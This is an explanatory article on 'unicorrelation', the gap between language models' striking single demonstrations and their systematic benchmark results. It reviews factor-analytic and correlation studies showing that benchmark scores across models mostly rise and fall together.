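# Unicorrelation: when a language model's striking demonstrations do not match its results on systematic tests

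## What does it mean for a capability not to correlate with others?

Unicorrelation is a mismatch between a language model's impressive demonstrations and its results on systematic tests. People judge a model partly by striking single results and partly by tests, and the two often disagree. A model may produce a proof that impresses mathematicians and then miscount the letters in a word, or fail on most other proofs of the same kind. In the narrower statistical sense, unicorrelation means that a capability does not correlate with other measured capabilities, so a model's rank on everything else does not help predict its rank on this one. The term has no settled use among researchers, who mostly discuss the matter as jaggedness or uneven capability.

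### Demonstrations, tests and capabilities

A demonstration is one success, or a few, that people show because it is striking, usually without a count of the attempts behind it. Examples are a screenshot of one clever answer and the pelican on a bicycle that people ask new models to draw. A systematic test is a set of tasks that testers fix in advance and run under stated conditions, counting every result. Most systematic tests of language models are benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers that developers use to compare their models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from the same contrast. Kearns calls judging a model from a few science questions anecdotal and thinks benchmarks are more robust, but also lists many ways in which benchmarks mislead.

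Kearns treats a capability as what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that researchers cannot measure directly, as they can height, but have to infer from several imperfect indicators, such as test scores. Somebody who wants a model to file a tax return cares whether it can do mathematics, and its score on any one mathematics benchmark matters only as a sign of that. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars on people who skip this inference. These people see a model answer International Mathematical Olympiad problems correctly and conclude that it reasons like an expert mathematician, although expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which the problems do not test.

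*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives the most exact working definition. A model has a capability if its average success, on a chosen measure, across a range of questions and prompt wordings is significantly above a stated baseline, and if small changes of wording do not destroy it. A single success is therefore not enough to show that a model has the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a similar philosophical account, in which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". That account separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A model may therefore have a capability and still fail because the tester asked badly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting or steering can bring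 out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through further training.

### Three gaps that people confuse

The complaint that a model's striking demonstrations do not match its test scores can mean three things, and people regularly use evidence for one as if it applied to another.

Two tests correlate weakly when the ranking of, say, twenty models on one test barely helps predict their ranking on the other. Strict unicorrelation is a weak correlation of this kind, so finding it requires comparing many models. A single model has only one score on each test, which isn't enough to show whether the tests correlate.

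Jaggedness is a property of a single model that is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people judge similar or easier. Every system is better at some things than at others, so a model counts as jagged only relative to someone's expectation of which tasks belong together.

A low success rate describes one model's performance on one kind of task and doesn't involve a second ability. Suppose a model solves 3 out of 100 problems of some kind and its developer publishes one of the three solutions. The solution is genuine, but a reader who concludes that the model can solve such problems will be wrong about 97 of the 100.

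A model can be jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others, even when capabilities correlate across models. Suppose every model were superb at algebra and poor at counting letters, but the models that were better at one were also slightly better at the other. Each model would be jagged, yet scores on the two tests would correlate almost perfectly, because both tests would rank the models in the same order. So even a long list of simple mistakes by capable models does not show that capabilities fail to correlate.

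Sometimes there is no gap, because the impressive result and the mistake come from different models. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that some people remember mistakes from trying the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, while others work with the newest models inside capable software. Both groups may be right about the systems they use.

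### Where the talk of jaggedness comes from

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with management consultants, circulated as a working paper in September 2023. In the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group staff to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, finished them 25.1% faster and did better work. On one managerial task, chosen because it lay beyond the model's abilities, those with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. The frontier between the two sorts of task is jagged because tasks that humans find about equally difficult lie on both sides of it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues state that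 they measure jaggedness against expectations based on human abilities. Their results describe people working with a model, not the model alone, and they tested only one task beyond the frontier.

The later phrase "jagged intelligence" shifted the meaning from assisted work to the model's own answers. Karpathy used it in a post on 25 July 2024 to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems and still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. A longer copy of the post, *Jagged Intelligence*, adds nonsensical tic-tac-toe moves and a model that counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultants study, replied to Karpathy within three minutes with a link to it, and that Karpathy answered that he might have come across the expression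 before. O'Toole thinks the study probably inspired the coinage, but Karpathy's answer doesn't confirm this.

Such examples age quickly, and anecdotes of failure, like anecdotes of success, are picked because they are striking. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, opens with the remark that an AI system might insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9, but it names no model and gives no count of how often this happens.

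A sounder description of jaggedness uses the whole profile of a model's results. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares two systems with the same average score, one of which fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Because the average hides this difference, the paper plots success against task difficulty and examines the shape of the curve. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a case where the right answer is known exactly. Small neural networks learned to predict the next state of an artificial game with an average error below 0.0003 bits, but on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to expose their errors, their probabilities were off by as much as 25 percentage points. These are toy networks, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

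This sort of unevenness can persist even as the average rises. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are the points where a model has solid knowledge, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Jaggedness persists here because Gans assumes that new knowledge arrives at the same rate everywhere, whereas real training may fill some gaps faster than others. The bridge helps with the confusion above because every span gets shorter from one generation of models to the next, so results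 on tests of any two stretches would improve together even though each generation would be as jagged as the last.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the common claim that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. This is a fair warning against judging a model by human expectations. Showing that skills are unrelated across models would take quite different evidence, and most measured scores suggest that models that do well on one skill tend to do well on similar ones.

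### A worked example of correlation

The correlation coefficient, usually written r, ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no straight-line trend. The following five models and three tests are invented.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
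| 2 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The correlation between A and B is calculated from each model's distance from the average, which is 60 on both tests. The distances are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 on A, and −30, −15, −5, 20 and 30 on B. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives 1,200 + 300 + 0 + 400 + 1,200 = 3,100. The sums of the squared distances are 4,000 for A and 2,450 for B, and the square root of their product is about 3,130. Dividing 3,100 by this gives a correlation, r, of 0.99. The average on C is 50, and the products of A with C are −800, 400, 0, −400 and 800, which add up to 0, so r is 0.

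Model 1 is the weakest on both A and B and model 5 is the strongest, but they tie on C. Someone who saw only C would rank them equal, and would rank model 1 above model 4, even though model 4 scores 60 points higher on A. If C is the kind of task that makes a good screenshot, model 1 will look as impressive as model 5.

Two tests can correlate perfectly even when models score much lower on one of them. If the five models scored 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a much harder test, D, every model would do badly, but D would still correlate perfectly with A because each score is a tenth of the model's score on A. When a model gets 80 on A and 8 on D, the gap reflects D's difficulty and is not evidence that the abilities the two tests measure are uncorrelated. If D were so hard that every model scored 0, the scores would not vary and r would be undefined.

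A coefficient of 0 rules out a straight-line trend in the data, but two tests can still have a curved relation that r misses. When scores bunch up near the top of a test, a straight line fits poorly even if the models rank in the same order on both tests. For this reason Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, correlates models' ranks instead of their raw scores. (By rank, A and B correlate perfectly, and A and C still have a correlation of 0.) Five models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were a random sample from a large population, the usual 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0 would run from about −0.88 to 0.88.

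### The one-factor equation

With dozens of tests there are hundreds of pairs to correlate, and statisticians look for a shorter description. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) traces the standard one to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and who explained this by a single general factor. In its simplest form the model is an equation for one system's score on one test:

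score = loading × general factor + specific part + error

The scores here are standardised, so each gives the distance from the test's average in units of the test's typical spread. The general factor is one number for each model, the same on every test. Each test has a loading, the same for every model, which measures how strongly scores on that test move with the general factor. The specific part is a number for each model on each test that would recur if someone repeated the measurement but has no counterpart on the other tests. Error is the part of the score that would change if someone repeated the measurement, for instance because the model gave a lucky answer the first time.

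If the specific parts and the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the general factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. If the second test's loading were 0.1 instead, the correlation would be 0.09, and if it were 0, that test would not correlate with any other.

Scores on such a test still differ from model to model, and in the equation these differences can come from error or from the specific part. The specific part is a lasting difference between models that the rest of their results does not predict. A test that graded models by coin toss would correlate with no other test, but it would not measure an independent capability. Because error alone can produce a lack of correlation, the definition of strict unicorrelation refers to the specific part. In the invented example,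 suppose the five models take test C again. If their scores are again close to 70, 30, 50, 30 and 70, the variation is specific. If they score 40, 60, 30, 70 and 50, the variation was mostly noise, and the test is unreliable. The residual, a model's actual score minus the score predicted from its other results, contains both error and the specific part, so one large residual is not enough to tell them apart.

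Kearns writes a more general version, x = Lf + e, which allows for several factors and puts everything else in the error term e. The thesis separates item-specific error, such as confusing phrasing, from measurement error, such as a tired test-taker. Both get in the way of measuring a general ability, but the item-specific part is the one that matters for unicorrelation. If that part persists, it may reflect a real skill or only a quirk of how the test's questions are worded.

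Few real capabilities have a loading of exactly 0. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a general trait for language models and a separate trait for each of 56 subjects, then expresses the difference between each subject's trait and the general one as an angle. The median angle is about 6 degrees (a sine of 0.106), so models rank almost the same on a typical subject as on the general trait. The largest is more than 48 degrees (a sine of 0.749), and the ranking of models on that subject contains information that the general trait does not.

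A capability needs some independence from others to deserve a separate name. Kearns compares two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. They should correlate with each other (psychologists call this convergent validity) and correlate less with a quiz on geography or history (discriminant validity). If every test correlated equally with every other, there would be no evidence for a mathematical capability distinct from general success at benchmarks. Conversely, two unrelated things can share a name, and participants in the workshop that Stanford HAI describes discussed the mistake of equating them, called the "jingle fallacy". When two tests of "reasoning" fail to correlate, the models may be behaving quite regularly, and the result may be surprising only because the tests share a label.

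The equation also doesn't explain why scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs success on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The difference should show in an ability that no developer has worked on, which would rise with the rest in the deep world but stay roughly where it was in the contingent one.

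## Do language models' test scores rise and fall together?

Language models' test scores mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI compared models' ranks on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Each pair had at least five models in common. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. The description of the analysis on Epoch AI's page swaps the same-category and different-category figures and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17.

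This agreement is why Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI reports that the correlation between a benchmark and the index ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the index includes each benchmark. Even so, the index is a poor guide to at least one benchmark, whose correlation with it is only 0.46.

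Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, and a list of their correlations doesn't show how many separate things the tests measure. Researchers use two related methods to find out.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.

1. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so a test with widely spread scores can't dominate.
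2. A computer finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win. This sum is the first principal component.
3. The computer finds the weighted sum with the largest variance among those that don't correlate with the first component, and continues in this way until there are as many components as benchmarks.
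4. The analyst divides each component's variance, called its eigenvalue, by the number of benchmarks. The result is the component's share of the total variance.

In the invented example of five models and three tests, tests A and B have a correlation of 0.99, while C has a correlation of 0 with A and −0.05 with B. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1.99, 1.00 and 0.01, which add up to 3. The first component is close to the sum of A and B and accounts for 66% of the variance. The second is almost entirely C and accounts for 33%. A capability that correlates with nothing else would, like C, appear as a component made of one test.

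If every pair among p tests had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + (p − 1) × r. For twelve tests that all correlated at 0.79, it would be 9.69, or 81% of the total variance. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation, so the two are not separate evidence. The first component's share also depends on the number of tests. It is 25% for four unrelated tests and can be as low as 2.5% for forty, so shares from collections of different sizes are hard to compare.

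### Factor analysis

Principal components divide up all the variation in the table, including error and variation specific to one test. If one benchmark has a confusing answer format, for example, the components include the format's effect on scores. Factor analysis tries to separate error and test-specific variation from the variation that tests share. It fits the one-factor equation, with more factors if the analyst asks for them. A test with a loading of 0.9 on a single factor shares 81% of its variance with that factor (0.9 squared), and the other 19% is specific variance or error. Kearns shows that principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with the error term set to zero.

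Factor analysts usually report a factor's share of the common variance, which is the variance that the extracted factors explain together. If the analyst extracts only one factor, its share is 100% whatever the data look like. Common variance also excludes the variance specific to each test, so a test uncorrelated with the others would hardly lower the share. The first factor could therefore hold three quarters of the common variance even if one of the tests measured an isolated capability.

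### How many dimensions to keep

When there are few models, unrelated tests correlate a little by chance, so even a table of random numbers has a first eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for this by comparing the real table's eigenvalues with those of many random tables of the same size. For the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, and so on, the analyst finds the value that only 5% of the random tables exceed. The analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than the value for its position.

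The threshold is higher when there are fewer models. The largest eigenvalue has to exceed 1.79 out of 12 with 96 models and twelve benchmarks, but about 2.9 out of 5 with seven models and five benchmarks. A small study can therefore miss a real second dimension. Henry Kaiser's older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 regardless of sample size, so it tends to keep too many.

Parallel analysis is of limited use for studying unicorrelation because it counts dimensions that several tests share, so it will usually miss a capability that only one test measures. A test that correlates with no other produces an eigenvalue of 1, as C roughly did, and the method's threshold is above 1. To find such a capability, a researcher has to look at that test's correlations with the others.

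### Three factors, one, five or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this question, compared 29 models dating from 2020 to January 2023. It used 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. The Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, pointed to three factors. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling in the narrow sense of predicting the next word of ordinary text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

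Twenty-nine models are few for 27 tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly, reaching 0.70 on a standard index where social scientists usually ask for at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks but placed questions from the law-school admission test in none of them. The factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). That training may partly explain why the two emerged as separate factors.

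David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reached a different answer in 2024 with a much larger sample. According to Kearns, they began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used twelve tests and, drawing on research on human abilities, expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. They found no acceptable statistical model with that division. The data instead fitted a model with one general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73.

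Kearns kept five factors with an even larger sample, so this result can't be treated simply as a bigger study correcting the earlier one. The thesis uses 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that language models once failed. Parallel analysis gave the five factors. With thousands of models, chance correlations are very small, so even small factors pass its test. *One Capability or Many?* cites another team that found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule together with a target for the total variance explained. The number of factors depends heavily on the sample and the rule used, but all these studies find mostly positive correlations.

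Some correlations between tasks are weak. In Kearns's data the average rank correlation was 0.64, and the highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list. The lowest was 0.11, between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is lying in a chain of statements. With more than 4,000 models, this lowest correlation is reliably above zero, but a model's rank on one task is nearly useless for predicting its rank on the other.

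### What newer collections of tests show

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

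The second component was borderline significant under parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software (0.42 for The Agent Company, which simulates office work), and negative for understanding video (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the article's title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The method calls for caution because many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way assumes some of the regularity that Epoch AI then found.

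*One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Zhu of Oxford, avoids filled-in scores. On 6 July 2026, Zhu saved a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which tests every model in the same harness. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. Four of the twelve are "economic": GDPval, which rates the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets tasks at a computer's command line; and two tests of dealing with simulated customers. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, physics, coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something the others do not, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds 59 minutes before capturing the data, according to the files' own timestamps.

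All 66 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The first principal component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 and explained 79.4% of the variance. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only one dimension. Parallel analysis can miss a test that is uncorrelated with all the others, but there was none here, since such a test would have produced an eigenvalue of 1 and no eigenvalue fell between 0.91 and 9.53.

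Zhu then removed the effect of release date and looked for an economic factor. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so by the rule fixed in advance, the test did not find a separate economic one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a harder selection of command-line tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding also loaded on it (0.82), as did a test of general knowledge with penalties for wrong answers (0.69). If that factor is real, "economic" is probably the wrong name for it. It also correlated at 0.67 with a factor for physics and hard reasoning, which is high for two supposedly distinct abilities.

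### Is one average enough?

Zhu's other test predicts models' scores on one benchmark, such as GDPval, from their scores on the remaining eleven. One forecast uses only the average of the eleven. Another uses the models' scores on three factors, which Zhu extracts from the eleven. Zhu splits the 96 configurations into five groups, estimates the factors and the prediction formula on four, and checks the forecasts on the fifth, so that no configuration is used to fit the formula that predicts its score.

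With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden economic benchmarks and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error on standardised scores by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The interval for the reduction was above zero for three of the four benchmarks but included zero for one of the customer-service tests. Using two, four or five factors also beat using the average.

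A dimension can therefore improve a forecast even if it is too small for parallel analysis to keep. With 96 configurations, parallel analysis would keep a second dimension only if its eigenvalue reached 1.57, whereas the forecasting test requires only a small, consistent gain. The extra information has little to do with economic work, however, since the average gain on the eight other benchmarks was larger, at 0.048.

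The result also depends on the prediction method. Zhu repeated the comparison with four methods, and another linear one, the elastic net, gave almost the same gain (0.036). Two decision-tree methods reversed the gain on all four economic benchmarks. Using three factors instead of the average raised squared error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted best, which is reasonable, since 96 rows are not many for training a tree. But the plan had not named a method, so the case for several factors is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

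This result shows that the three factors predicted better than the plain average, not that three factors are better than one. The first factor on its own did badly, explaining 11% of the variance. Zhu also did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so a forecast for GDPval could draw on Terminal-Bench. The test therefore can't show that academic benchmarks alone would be enough to predict professional work.

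### How much of the correlation is progress or size

If every child in a school, from six-year-olds to sixteen-year-olds, took a reading test and an arithmetic test, the two sets of scores would correlate strongly, largely because older children do better at both. A table of language models' scores has the same problem with both release date and size, because later models and larger models are better at nearly everything.

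The usual remedy is to fit a line or curve that predicts each benchmark's scores from the models' release dates or sizes, subtract the predicted scores from the actual ones, and repeat the analysis on the differences. The table lists the published results.

| Study | Models | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
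| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 89, one setting each | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The correlations shrink but do not disappear, and how far they shrink is uncertain. Zhu's main estimate is a fall of 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 to a rise of 5.3. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and recorded the prediction as failed. For 58 configurations with known training compute, removing date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3.

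Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. In the thesis's simplest analysis, one factor had 72% of the common variance, and in its preferred model, which takes size into account, the largest had 41%. The preferred model also puts the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near the floor and ceiling of a test. This change of scale accounts for the whole fall, since the largest factor also had 41% when Kearns used the new scale without size. Zhu acknowledges having set the 15-point threshold after misreading the fall as an effect of size. On Zhu's data, a similar change of scale raised the first factor's share to 91.8%, which is another reason not to rely on these percentages.

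Another part of the thesis shows that a model's scores on other tasks contain information that its size does not. Kearns hid each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores. The average squared error was 3.56 for forecasts from size alone, 1.47 from the principal components of the other tasks, and 1.16 from Kearns's factors. Size may also be a cause of general ability, much as age is for the schoolchildren, and an ability with a known cause is still real. Similarly, newer models have better data and training methods, so an analyst who removes the effect of release date also removes some real improvement.

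### Has the general factor weakened?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the first component over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Most scores come from developers' own reports, and more than half of the possible scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with a typical 40–60% in tests of human abilities. Removing a straight-line trend in release date lowered that share to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten pairs of the five benchmarks still correlated positively.

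Krakauer found that a single dimension explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. The share fell to 80% for seven models from the following six months, and to 64% for the four models after that, when systems such as OpenAI's o1 began to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, a share of 64% is a first eigenvalue of 2.56. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, so that any remaining correlation was accidental, 5% of the shuffled tables had a first eigenvalue above 2.56, and chance would produce values that high more often with only four models. Four models are therefore too few to establish even one shared dimension, let alone a decline in it, so Krakauer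 treats the figure as descriptive.

A more robust version of the claim uses all five benchmarks and only the two earlier periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, and it passed parallel analysis both times. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers designing models in increasingly different ways, and rules out progress over time by arguing that there is hardly any within six months. However, the first period lasted thirteen months, and scores on the competition mathematics benchmark were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so progress could account for more of the 92% than of the 77%. With only seven models in each period, one unusual model can also shift the result.

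Krakauer also reports that beneath the general factor, abilities trade off against each other, such as knowledge against programming. After subtracting the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce this pattern. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five residuals must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five tests with equally variable residuals, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if no abilities traded off. The two clearly positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), are more informative because they show that the tests in each pair have something in common beyond the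 general factor.

### Models released together

A strong correlation across generations can vanish entirely among models of the same age. Take eight invented models and two tests.

| Generation | Scores on test X | Scores on test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 20, 20, 30, 30 |
| New | 70, 80, 70, 80 | 70, 70, 80, 80 |

Within each generation the correlation is 0, because a model that scores 30 on X is as likely to score 20 on Y as 30. Across all eight models it is 0.96, because the two generations' averages are 50 points apart, while scores within a generation differ by only 10 points. Somebody choosing among the four new models would still learn nothing about Y from X.

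Real leaderboards have some of this structure. When Zhu had a computer group 409 configurations by their factor scores, it found two groups. One had 302 mostly older configurations with low scores and a median release date of September 2025, and the other had 107 newer ones with high scores and a median of March 2026. The groups differed in overall ability rather than in particular strengths. Epoch AI makes the same point about individual benchmarks. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results for models ranging from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

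Test scores seem to be less correlated among models released around the same time, but still correlated. Among the seven models that Krakauer took from a single half-year, one component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Even a real drop in correlation within a generation would not show that abilities have become less related, because measurement error lowers the correlation more when models are close in ability. Suppose two tests measure the same skill, each with random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the skill has a standard deviation of 20 points across all generations, the tests correlate at 0.94 (400 divided by 425). If it has a standard deviation of only 5 points among models released together, they correlate at 0.5 (25 divided by 50). Repeating the tests, as with test C, would show whether a low correlation among new models is only noise.

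## Which capabilities stand apart from the rest, and why?

Few of the capabilities measured so far stand apart from the rest. The best candidates are picture puzzles and some aspects of behaviour, such as whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most of the better-known examples either reflect a single model's uneven results or come from tests that correlate with other tests about as strongly as usual.

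### Picture puzzles

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts for language models three simple tests that neuropsychologists use to isolate basic abilities in people. In Raven's matrices, the model has to work out the rule that completes a grid of patterns with one missing. In the spatial working memory test, it opens boxes in search of hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes it could have ruled out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it sorts cards by a rule that it must infer from feedback and that changes without warning. Ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, took text and image versions of the tests.

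As a group, these basic tasks do not stand apart. Models' average scores on them correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, but all of it is well above zero.

The exception was the image version of Raven's matrices, which had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Noise alone probably doesn't explain this, because the test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. The low correlation across models may therefore be real, reflecting an ability that both puzzle tests measure and the standard benchmarks mostly miss.

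These correlations come from very few models, though. The 0.87 is based on six, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. If the 0.09 is based on all ten, its interval runs from −0.57 to 0.68. Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning on the matrices for only Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, because those models otherwise used up their output limits, and this may have changed the ranking.

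Comparing two versions of the same task gives firmer evidence that pictures cause trouble. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the spatial test when it saw only an image of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also had a text description, although the text contained no new information. Eleven people did about equally well with text and with images. Models as a group did better on text in all three tests. Since many models share this uneven profile, their text and image scores could still be highly correlated. But the gap suggests how picture tasks could stand apart from the rest. A model has to read a picture correctly before it can reason about it, so one that reads pictures badly will fail however well it reasons.

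Image scores can also vary widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy image version of the spatial test, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Scores from a single run of such an unstable test would correlate weakly with other measures.

Reading an analogue clock is another picture task. A model that solves olympiad mathematics problems but misreads a clock has uneven abilities. However memorable the contrast, two results from one model are not enough to show that clock reading stands apart from other capabilities.

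### Scientific ideas

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) put 155 open-ended scientific questions to 19 models, or 30 if versions with different reasoning settings are counted separately. A typical question is what experiment could detect a new fundamental force. The model keeps adding ideas until one is incoherent or too close to an earlier one, and its score is the number of acceptable ideas. An older benchmark, AidanBench, uses the same method with general questions.

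Scores on the tests of general and scientific creativity correlated at 0.76, slightly above the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. Scientific creativity is therefore not unusually distinct from general creativity. Mathur and colleagues put more weight on the departures from the trend. OpenAI's models improved in general creativity but levelled off on the scientific questions, whereas Anthropic's did better on science than expected from their general scores.

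When models from the same family have similar residuals, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance and may reflect how each company trains its models. The evidence is weaker than the number of points on the graph suggests, because several points show the same model at different reasoning settings. Epoch AI's second component also separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, which makes a lasting difference between the companies more plausible.

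Mathur and colleagues also found that the strongest models vary most from question to question, which they call another form of jaggedness. The scoring rule alone would produce some of that variation. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of producing an acceptable next idea on every question. It will average p/(1 − p) ideas before its first failure, which is 19 ideas if p is 95% and about 32 if p is 97%. The standard deviation is slightly larger than the average in both cases, so the better model's scores spread more widely even though its ability is the same on every question. In practice, p falls as the obvious ideas run out, which narrows the spread.

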